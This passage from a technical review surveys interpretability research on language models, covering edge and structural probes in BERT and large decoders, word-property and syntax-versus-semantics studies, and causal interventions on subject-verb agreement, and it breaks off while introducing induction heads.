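Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued for a pipeline in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They used eight labelling tasks and edge probing. An edge probe receives only the hidden states of one or two stretches of text, and has to label the stretch or the relation between the two. In "Mary handed John the drink", a probe might receive the hidden states for "handed" and "John" and have to label John as the recipient. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it needs about the other words must already be in those hidden states.

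The probe reads a mixture of all the layers. For a token with hidden states h(0) to h(L), it uses

mixture = γ × [s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(L) h(L)]

where γ sets the overall scale and the weights s(ℓ) add up to one. Training adjusts the weights along with the probe, so a layer that helps with the task should get a larger weight. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

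centre of gravity = 0 × s(0) + 1 × s(1) + … + L × s(L)

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1, 2 and 3, for example, it is 2.1.

The researchers also trained a series of probes in which each had access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = [1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + L × Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

The table gives both measures for BERT Large, which has 24 layers.

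| Task | What the probe predicts | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Entities | Whether a name is a person, a place and so on | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 6.5 | 13.6 |
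| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | Details of a role, such as whether someone acted on purpose | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | How two things are related, such as cause and effect | 9.4 | 12.8 |

The expected layers follow the classical order closely, but they are averages, and individual sentences can depart from that order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes favoured reading "Toronto" as a city in the earlier layers. They switched to an organisation, the team, only after they had identified Toronto's semantic role as the thing being smoked. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can revise lower-level decisions using higher-level information.

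### Statistical tests of the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested how well the two measures match the classical order. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be due to chance with only eight tasks (p = 0.44). The centre of gravity matches less well mainly because proto-roles and relations, which come late by expected layer, have lower centres of gravity than most of the grammatical tasks.

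The expected layer is also easy to misread. In all eight tasks the largest gain came in the first four layers, and in six of them it came at layer 1. Suppose half of the total gain comes at layer 1 and the other half is spread evenly over layers 1 to 24. The expected layer is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.75, although nothing special happens at layer 6 or 7. The gains for the most semantic tasks were also the most evenly spread, which raises their expected layer even if no high layer specialises in them. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

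They also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which reported surface information in the bottom layers of the 12-layer BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Probes for the two surface properties, sentence length and which words occur, did best at layers 3 and 4. But all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. Some peaks were also barely higher than the scores at other layers. For tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

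To check this with a different method, Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that learns which tokens and layers to weight in each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded the layer it weighted most after each of 30 rounds of training. The rank correlation between this layer and the classical order was 0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement, and fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. The most heavily weighted layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. The choice of token was more stable. For example, the probe for tense gave most weight to the verb or its ending at almost every layer.

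This is strong evidence against a sharp boundary between syntactic and semantic layers in BERT, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of information develop together. The five "semantic" tasks included tense, subject number and object number, which Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer are arguably grammatical. If so, they should peak at similar layers to the syntactic tasks. Detecting a word that doesn't fit its sentence is more clearly semantic, and it peaked at layer 12. GridLoc also contains a small recurrent network that processes the whole sentence, so it could compute some of the grammatical information itself and obscure real differences between layers.

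### Word properties in encoders and large decoders

Tikhomirova and Wulff looked for an order in a different kind of information, the psychological properties of single words. Their 58 properties include how common a word is, at what age people learn it, how quickly they recognise it, how concrete or pleasant it is, and how strongly they associate it with touch, smell or movements of the hand. Most of the values come from human ratings or reaction times, and the rest from counts in text. The researchers chose 9,966 words with good coverage across these properties.

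The five encoders were BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, DeBERTa-v3 Large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, with 304 to 570 million parameters and 24 layers each. The five decoders were Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-24B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, with 14 to 32 billion parameters and 24 to 64 layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained a vector for each word in three ways:

- Isolated: the model reads the word alone.
- Template: the model reads "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" with the word filled in.
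- Averaged: the model reads 50 sentences from the web that contain the word, and the researchers average its vectors.

For every combination of property, model, layer and method, they fitted a linear regression to random subsets of 4,000 words and tested it on held-out words. Their main measure at each layer was selectivity, defined here as the R² on the real values minus the R² on shuffled ones.

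To locate a property, they first subtracted the lowest selectivity of any layer, so that d(ℓ) = selectivity(ℓ) − lowest selectivity. They then computed a centre of mass, using relative depth ℓ/L so that models with different numbers of layers are comparable:

centre of mass = [sum of (ℓ/L) × d(ℓ)] / [sum of d(ℓ)]

If a four-layer model has selectivities of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, the values of d are 0, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, and the centre of mass is (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10)/0.30, or 0.58. Selectivities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 also give 0.58, even though the property is almost equally readable at every layer. A centre of mass therefore shows where a property is easiest to read, but not how much the layers differ.

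The order was largely the same across models. Frequency and other properties of a word's use peaked early, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning peaked later. With the averaged vectors, the rank correlation between two models' centres of mass was above 0.30 for every pair, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type (encoder or decoder). The correlations remained after excluding the properties derived from text counts, so word frequency alone can't explain them. Models of the same type resembled each other more than they resembled models of the other type.

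Selectivity did not peak in the final layer for any property in any model. In the decoders, only 0.86% of the peaks were in the last fifth of the layers, compared with 7.41% in the encoders. If peaks were spread evenly, the figure would be about 20%.

The result for encoders, however, depends on the measure. By raw R², 29.66% of their peaks were in the last fifth, more than an even share, while the decoders' figure was still only 0.52%. Selectivity gives a different result because it subtracts the scores on shuffled values, which are negative. For example, a layer that scored 0.55 on the real values and −0.15 on the shuffled ones would have higher selectivity (0.70) than a layer that scored 0.60 and −0.05 (0.65). It would predict the real values less well, but its regression would overfit the shuffled values more. The last layers of these decoders are therefore a poor place to read word properties,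 but this is less certain for the encoders.

The extraction method mattered about as much as the choice of model. Giving the model context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped with all 58 properties. It also flattened the profiles: large parts of the network stayed at 80% to 90% of the peak, whereas isolated words gave sharper and later peaks. Some of those sharper peaks may have little to do with meaning, because massive activations usually occur at the first token of the text, and an isolated word contains that token if the decoder's input has no special start token.

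The decoders were also much larger and newer than the encoders, and some had further training as assistants, so the differences between the groups may not come from model type. A shift towards predicting the next token is still a plausible reason for the decoders' weak last layers. The shared order is better evidence, because it appeared despite all the differences between the models. But it is an order among properties of words, so it is little evidence of whether a model parses a sentence before interpreting it.

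### Word identity and inflection

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compares encoders and decoders that overlap more in size. GPT-2 small, for instance, is about the same size as BERT Base. The 25 models are three encoders, 21 decoders and one encoder-decoder, and they range from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. The study includes several of the larger models both before and after training as an assistant.

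The researchers trained one probe to predict each word's dictionary form and another to predict its inflection. "Walked" and "walk" share a dictionary form, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection, the past tense. They used annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They compared a linear probe with a small nonlinear one to see how directly a layer encodes the information.

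The linear probe identified dictionary forms most accurately in the earliest layers, at 80% to 100%, and less accurately in later ones. In English, accuracy fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3 Large, from about 90% to 30%, and comparatively little in Pythia 6.9B. Next-token prediction can't fully explain the decline, because DeBERTa is an encoder. It was trained to judge whether each word in a text was original or a replacement, which doesn't require it to output the word itself. The nonlinear probe lost less accuracy with depth, which suggests that later layers kept some of the information about the word in a less accessible form.

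Inflection followed a different pattern. The linear probe was 90% to 100% accurate at every layer in nearly all the models and languages, and the nonlinear probe did no better. Turkish, which builds words from long chains of suffixes, was the hardest language, with accuracies of 85% to 92%. In Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, the two models for which Li and Subramani had training checkpoints, the probes could identify inflection early in training, and their accuracy then stayed stable.

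Selectivity for dictionary forms was close to zero, largely because of the task itself, so it is less of a warning sign than it would usually be. The control gives every word an arbitrary label, and a dictionary form is almost an arbitrary label too, so a probe that can recognise individual words will succeed at both. The falling accuracy therefore shows that the word becomes harder to recognise, but it isn't evidence that early layers group "walk" with "walked".

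In these results, as in the older picture, information about the word itself is strongest near the input, both in BERT and in modern decoders of up to 8 billion parameters. The rest of the older picture fits the results poorly, because inflection is a grammatical property but isn't concentrated in any one layer. Li and Subramani also shifted hidden states along directions associated with inflection, but they measured the effect only on their probes, not on the models' output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use those directions.

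### Sentence structure and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They paired each of about 2,000 English sentences, six to ten words long, with a syntactic partner and a semantic partner. The syntactic partner has the same sequence of word classes but an unrelated meaning, so "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The semantic partner is a paraphrase with a different structure, so "We must carefully observe the rules" is paired with "The rules must be followed with care".

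At each layer, the researchers compared the original sentences with their partners using the neighbour-rank measure, which runs from about 0 to 1. They represented each sentence by either concatenating or averaging the vectors of its last few tokens. Averaging, which discards token order, lowered the similarity between syntactic partners and raised it between paraphrases.

When the vectors were concatenated, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and did not clearly drop until the last layer. Meaning therefore becomes prominent later than grammar, which remains prominent throughout.

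The high syntactic similarity at the start may not mean that the model has parsed the sentences. Two sentences count as syntactic partners if their word classes match, and a model's input vectors already contain a good deal of information about word class. Placing these vectors end to end gives something close to a list of word classes before the model has done any parsing. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with the same list can have different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last phrase modifies the verb, while in "I liked the twist in the plot" it modifies "twist". They checked samples of their sentence patterns and found that each usually had a single structure, but the experiment can't show at which layer the model works out that structure.

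To test whether grammar and meaning are separable, the researchers built a centroid, or average vector, for each. For a sentence with vector X, the syntactic centroid S is the average over other sentences with the same word classes, so their different meanings roughly cancel out. The semantic centroid T is the average over translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share its meaning but differ in words and structure. They then removed the part of X that lies along S or T, using the amnesic probing formula with the centroid in place of a trained probe's direction.

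Removing the semantic centroid considerably lowered semantic similarity, mostly in the central layers, but left syntactic similarity almost intact. Removing the syntactic centroid considerably lowered syntactic similarity and also clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases. The researchers suggest that meaning depends partly on grammatical information, such as which noun comes before the verb, whereas a sentence's grammatical structure can be preserved without its meaning.

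They also trained a probe to identify which of 96 word-class patterns a sentence had. Separately, they measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the score at the best layer, before and after removing each centroid.

| Model and test | Nothing removed | Semantic centroid removed | Syntactic centroid removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, word-class pattern | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
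| DeepSeek-V3, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2 7B, word-class pattern | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2 7B, paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B, word-class pattern | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B, paraphrase | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

In all three models, each centroid mainly carries the information it is meant to capture. But the asymmetry disappears in the paraphrase test, where removing the syntactic centroid slightly improves results. Perhaps sentences are easier to match by meaning once they no longer resemble others with the same grammar. The evidence that grammar and meaning are partly separable is stronger than the evidence that meaning depends on grammar.

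The two smaller models had syntactic profiles similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and in both, paraphrase similarity peaked at an inner layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the peak came much earlier than in the other two models, and it was followed by a deep dip that neither of them had. The general pattern therefore held from roughly 7 to 671 billion parameters, but the relative depth of the semantic peak varied. The study covers only decoders, so it includes no comparison with BERT.

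Acevedo and colleagues also found that syntax emerged faster than semantics during the training of Pythia 6.9B. Syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the sentence vectors very early in training, while the share of the semantic centroids grew more gradually. In the fully trained DeepSeek-V3, the two together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers.

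### Evidence from vector lengths

A probe can learn a task by itself, so some researchers have studied the order of linguistic information across layers without one. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) picked one token at a given layer and measured the cosine between its hidden state and that of every token in the text. They then fitted a line that predicts each hidden state's length from its cosine. They called the chosen token a repelling magnet if hidden states that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. The strength of the magnet is the R² of the line.

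They applied this to 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For the decoders, they repeated each paragraph and analysed only the second copy, as in echo embeddings. In the early layers of all five models, function words such as "the" and "and" tended to be repelling magnets. The correlation between a word's type and its magnet strength reached 0.8 and weakened with depth.

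Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that grammar comes first, and tested the idea in versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. Setting strong repelling magnets to zero at layer 1 reduced accuracy at part-of-speech tagging to 6.8%, compared with 74.0% when the same number of random tokens were zeroed. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell less, to 61.1%, compared with 77.9% for random tokens. At layer 12, zeroing strong attracting magnets reduced accuracy on the reviews to 69.6%, compared with 90.4% for random tokens, but hardly affected tagging.

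The early-layer result is striking, but the control is incomplete because random tokens include many content words. Removing other function words would show whether the effect depends on being a magnet or only on being a function word. The evidence that late magnets don't matter for grammar is weaker. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was 94.9% whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens, which suggests that few or no tokens there met their threshold for a strong magnet. They also didn't run these tests on any decoder. Only the correlation between word type and geometry in early layers carries over to decoders, and it is compatible with a pipeline but doesn't require one.

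### A rough order without a strict pipeline

Evidence from large decoders counts against the idea that each kind of linguistic information has its own range of layers, as it would in a strict pipeline. Inflection can be read from the first layer to the last in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and representations of sentences with the same word classes stay similar throughout DeepSeek-V3. A strict pipeline would also require each stage to use the output of the one before. Probes and similarity scores can't establish whether this happens, because they don't test cause and effect.

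Large decoder-only models still show a rough order, with information about individual words most accessible near the input and information about the meaning of a whole sentence becoming prominent in deeper layers. The transformer's design makes this order expected, because the input vectors represent single tokens and combining them takes some layers of attention. The order is therefore likely to hold in even larger models, but it is also less surprising than the original claim about BERT.

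The more specific parts of that claim are largely untested in large models. Neither Tikhomirova and Wulff nor Acevedo and colleagues repeated the eight edge-probing tasks, so their results don't show whether a large decoder identifies grammatical links before semantic roles, or semantic roles before coreference. Such a test would have to account for the causal mask.

The order is too rough for choosing a layer in advance. The syntactic studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed most often found the best layer in the middle of the network, but information about meaning peaks much earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2 7B. Anyone probing a new decoder should therefore test all its layers, or at least a sample across its full depth, and leave out the last few only after checking them.

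## Syntax that can be read out and syntax the model uses

Probes can recover a good deal of grammar from the hidden states of BERT and large decoders, but that doesn't show that the models use this grammar to predict words. Subject-verb agreement is a good test case because researchers have both probed for it and intervened on it.

### The structural probe

A dependency parse links every word of a sentence, apart from the main verb, to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", a common scheme links "mouse" to "moves", "cat" to "mouse", "by" to "cat", and each "the" to its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path joining them. The path from "cat" to "moves" goes through "mouse", so their tree distance is 2.

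| Word | Tree distance to "moves" | Distance in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 5 |
| mouse | 1 | 4 |
| by | 3 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 |
| cat | 2 | 1 |

The verb agrees with "mouse", the noun closest to it in the tree, even though "cat" is closer to it in the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states encode these distances. Their probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, which predicts the distance between words i and j as

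d(i, j) = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In other words, it subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting entries. To train B, they took parsed sentences and minimised the total of

(1/n²) × the sum of |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)| over all pairs of words

where n is the number of words in each sentence.

Suppose the hidden states have three entries, with (0, 0, 7) for "moves", (1, 0, 2) for "mouse" and (1, 1, 9) for "cat". If B keeps the first two entries and drops the third, the difference between "cat" and "moves" is (1, 1), and its squared length is 2. The squared distance for each of the other two pairs is 1, so all three match the tree. Without B, the squared distance from "moves" is 6 for "cat" and 26 for "mouse", which would wrongly place "cat" closer than "mouse". Squaring helps because squared distances add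 up along a path when each link is at right angles to the others. With B but without squaring, the distance from "cat" to "moves" would be only 1.41 instead of 2.

Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by joining all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. They then calculated the share of correct links, ignoring their direction and any punctuation.

| Source of the vectors or tree | Correct links |
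|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network has mixed in context | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most useful comparison, because a probe can recover many short links from any vectors that mix neighbouring words. Training on language accounts for the remaining gain of about 23 points in BERT Large. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once B's output had 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 768 or 1,024 in the hidden states. A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of Bh. At layer 16 of BERT Large, it correctly identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

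These results are good evidence that BERT's hidden states contain approximate parse trees. They are weaker evidence about how BERT would choose between "moves" and "move", because the probed sentence already contains the verb. Hewitt makes this point in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work. The post also shows four example sentences in which the distance the probe measures between subject and verb stays small even as more nouns come between them.

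### Controlled sentences in decoders

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the structural probe much more thoroughly. They trained it and a variant, the Polar Probe, on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT Large. The Polar Probe also predicts the direction and type of each link. On ordinary web text, both probes recovered links far more accurately than raw distances between hidden states did, so the basic finding carries over from BERT to decoders about 20 times its size.

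The researchers then generated 80,000 sentences, varying one property at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from the verb without introducing another noun. When the two words were three positions apart, the share of sentences in which the probe linked them was about 40 percentage points lower. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. In the web text, the probe did no better than raw distances at a depth of 10.

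Nearby nouns caused even clearer errors. In sentences with a single prepositional phrase, like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree of six words has only five links, so each wrong link replaces a correct one. Incorrect parses outnumbered correct ones, and errors became more frequent when the verb had the wrong form for its subject.

The predictability of the words made little difference, which is evidence against the worry that the probe only detects familiar word combinations. The researchers suggest that the probe should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences.

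The probe did worse when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". In earlier work that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite, language models' own predictions showed the opposite pattern. The models were more confident of the correct verb form when the second noun had the same number as the first. The probe can therefore do badly on sentences where the model predicts the verb well, so a wrong tree is poor evidence that the model will choose the wrong verb.

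The probe's training probably explains part of the failure, because most links in the training text join adjacent words, which favours a matrix B that places neighbours close together. The model may also encode the tree in a form that a linear map distorts, or may not encode it fully.

The problem with prepositional phrases was somewhat milder in BERT, and Diego-Simón and colleagues link this to BERT's two-way attention. But the difference could also come from relative depth, since layer 16 is halfway through the two decoders and two-thirds of the way through BERT Large.

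### Tree scores and grammar tests

If models relied on the trees that probes find, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this relationship in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters (21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders). They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability.

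They trained three kinds of probe on each model and fitted a line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = a + b × probe accuracy

| Probe | Slope b | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural probe restricted to rotating and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Probe that picks the word each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are 10 percentage points more accurate would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The slope is not significantly different from zero, and the fitted line explains only about 5% of the variation between models. For subject-verb agreement alone, the slope is −0.108, which is also not significant.

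The one exception among BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar was the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Two of the three probes predicted accuracy there, and the structural probe's slope was 0.165. Agarwal and colleagues treat this result cautiously because a control probe significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, even though they had trained it to recover similarities between word meanings, which should have nothing to do with syntax. With so many comparisons, a single correlation can easily be misleading.

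Overall tree accuracy mostly counts links that have no bearing on a given test, such as the one between "the" and its noun. The researchers therefore took four difficult tests and checked only the link that mattered for each, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of the four, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model passes on 70%, they will agree by chance in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of sentences.

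The study makes a strong case against using a tree score as a substitute for a grammar test. It is weaker evidence that models don't use syntactic structure, partly because the probe and the test draw on different hidden states. A decoder chooses between "is" and "are" using the hidden state just before the verb. The structural probe reads the subject-verb link from the state at the verb, which the model computes only after receiving the verb. A decoder could therefore use the correct subject to choose the verb form without encoding the link accurately in the later state.

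### Three measurements of the same sentences

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for the point at which readable information fails to reach the output. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. Guessing the nearest noun works for "told" and fails for "promised". The test has 48 sentences, divided equally between English, Chinese and German, and measures three things for each:

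- Behaviour is whether the model gives the correct name a higher probability when it answers a question or chooses a paraphrase.
- Readout is whether the correct name scores higher when the researchers apply the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer.
- Recoverability is whether a linear probe, trained on the other 47 sentences, can identify the correct name from the hidden states.

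Guessing gives 0.5 on all three measures. The table shows the average of the two tasks for behaviour and the score at the best layer for the other two measures.

| Model | Behaviour | Readout | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
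| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 E4B Instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the probe was always the most accurate, and the models' answers were never more accurate than the readout. The largest gap was in Qwen3 0.6B Instruct, which answered only 25% of subject-control questions correctly, although a probe identified the right person in 90% of those sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information but tend to choose the nearest noun when they answer.

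Part of this ordering comes from the method, because the highest probe score among many layers and several combinations of word positions tends to exceed an average of two tasks. This selection matters most for the base Gemma model, the apparent exception. Its probe score of 0.604 is 29 correct out of 48, and random guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time at any single layer and combination. With dozens of attempts, that score is weak evidence that the probe found anything. Lu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's unusual design may keep earlier layers more compatible with the output matrix, but there may have been little readable information to lose.

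A probe can also succeed by learning that "promised" goes with the first name, so the researchers tested it on verbs they had left out of its training. In the six smaller models, accuracy on subject control dropped sharply, so their high scores may mostly reflect recognition of the verb. In Qwen3 14B Instruct, accuracy fell only from 0.958 to 0.944 with the study's default choice of word positions.

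For this larger model, however, the behavioural gap depends heavily on the prompt. On subject-control paraphrases, the model scored only 0.583 while the probe scored 1.000. With two other prompt formats, averaged over both orders of the answer options, its subject-control scores were 0.938 and 0.958. The researchers reject option order as an explanation because balancing it did not close the gap for Qwen3 0.6B Instruct, but that argument does not apply to the 14B model. The subject-control probe is therefore convincing only for the largest model, whose gap is small once the options are balanced. The smaller models have a large gap, but their probe results are doubtful.

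### Interventions on agreement

Experiments that change a model's internal state give more direct evidence that it uses syntactic information. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces how Gemma 2B matches a verb to its subject in English and Spanish.

The researchers used pairs of sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They patched one component at a time and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb form. In both languages, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head. Its output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other.

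A neuron in the same layer's MLP takes the dot product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights. The result is positive for plural subjects, which makes the neuron raise the scores of words such as "are", and negative for singular subjects, which makes it raise the scores of "is" and "has". Other neurons in later layers respond similarly.

In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. This made the plural verb more likely than the singular, and subtracting the direction in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. The top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

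Gemma 7B has a head with a similar role in layer 22, and Gemma 2 2B has one in layer 19. In all three models, the head lies roughly 70% to 80% of the way through the network. The English direction had a weaker effect on Spanish in Gemma 2 2B, where it fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects. The function, its approximate position and much of its causal role still carried over between models, which is more than has been shown for most findings about syntax.

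Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended this approach to 29 languages and five families of decoders. Their prompts named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. They copied the output of each attention head from a run with one pronoun into a run with another, and calculated

recovery = (patched − original) / (target − original)

where each term is the score of the target verb form minus that of its rival. If the difference is −3 in the original run, 3 in the target run and −1.5 after patching, the head recovers 1.5/6, or 25%, of the change.

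Within each model, the same heads tended to matter in languages whose verbs change with the subject. In languages without these changes, such as Chinese, the pattern of important heads was less similar. English was in between, and was closer to the first group in cases such as "he speaks", where the verb takes an ending. This is good evidence that the shared heads are involved in agreement itself, because a general mechanism for predicting verbs should not depend on whether the verb takes an ending.

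However, Gidi and colleagues compared the size of each head's effect and ignored its sign, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another would count as shared. They also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and did not examine the MLPs that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found important. Agreement may work differently in ordinary sentences, since a request to conjugate a verb places the subject immediately before the verb.

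Patching, like steering, can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, so the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends repeating it with different words and sentence patterns. The results for Gemma 2B are more convincing than a single patch because the findings about the head, the neuron and the direction support one another. But they concern only whether the subject is singular or plural. They don't show that the model builds a parse tree to identify the subject, so they don't confirm what the structural probe found in BERT.

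### Using probes to choose where to intervene

One could still defend probes as a low-compute way to find candidates for intervention. Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, and a probe can suggest which layer to examine first.

The interventions by Lu and colleagues partly support this defence. They copied hidden states between sentences, one layer at a time, and found the layer where this most affected answers to subject-control questions. In the two base models they tested, that layer was at or near the one where the probe worked best. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the effect peaked at layer 9 and the probe at layer 7. In the two models trained as assistants, the effect peaked ten layers after the probe, at layer 26 instead of 16 in Qwen3 0.6B Instruct and at layer 27 instead of 17 in the 14B version. A search limited to the layers around the probe's peak would have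 missed the strongest effects in both.

The probe's direction was even less useful than its layer. Adding the direction to the hidden states of Qwen3 0.6B Instruct corrected none of the wrong subject-control answers at any strength tested. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà first used patching to find the relevant head and then took a direction from its output. That direction did control the verb.

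Amnesic probing tests the direction a probe finds by deleting it. The studies that Agarwal and colleagues review suggest that such tests are worth running but can't be assumed to work. In one, from 2021, Tucker and colleagues altered hidden states according to what a probe had found. This could change a model's behaviour predictably, but the effects varied across models and probes. It is therefore reasonable to use a probe to choose candidates to test, provided that researchers also test other layers and don't treat a failed intervention as proof that the model ignores the information.

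### Whether the evidence was stronger in BERT

BERT has some advantages as evidence that hidden states contain syntax. Researchers have probed it far more often and have used it to check whether a probe has found syntax or is only recognising words. The trees that probes recover from it also seem somewhat more robust to an intervening noun.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this problem by reversing the usual direction of a probe. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from known features of a word, including its part of speech, its place in the parse tree and a vector for its meaning. They then leave out one set of features and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If it rises from 40% to 45% without syntax, then syntax accounts for 5 percentage points that the other features don't explain. Syntactic and lexical features each contributed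 independently. The only text model in the study was BERT Base, so the result has yet to be tested in a decoder, and the method does not show whether the model uses either kind of feature.

Probe evidence from BERT was never stronger than probe evidence from decoder-only models in showing that a model uses the syntax it contains. The original structural probe study included no interventions, and few of the syntax studies that followed did. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do cite some causal evidence for BERT, a 2022 intervention study by Lasri and colleagues which found that the model relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number to make verbs agree. Like the intervention work on Gemma, this result supports only the limited conclusion that the model uses information about number.

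## Attention-head circuits from small models to larger ones

Grammatical agreement in Gemma 2B depends heavily on one attention head, whereas the two best-known circuits combine several. Researchers identified both circuits in small decoders. Later studies have mostly traced them in models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and a few experiments on other behaviours have used models of up to 70 billion.

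### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. An induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. In general, it continues A B … A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "Ada" to the hidden state.
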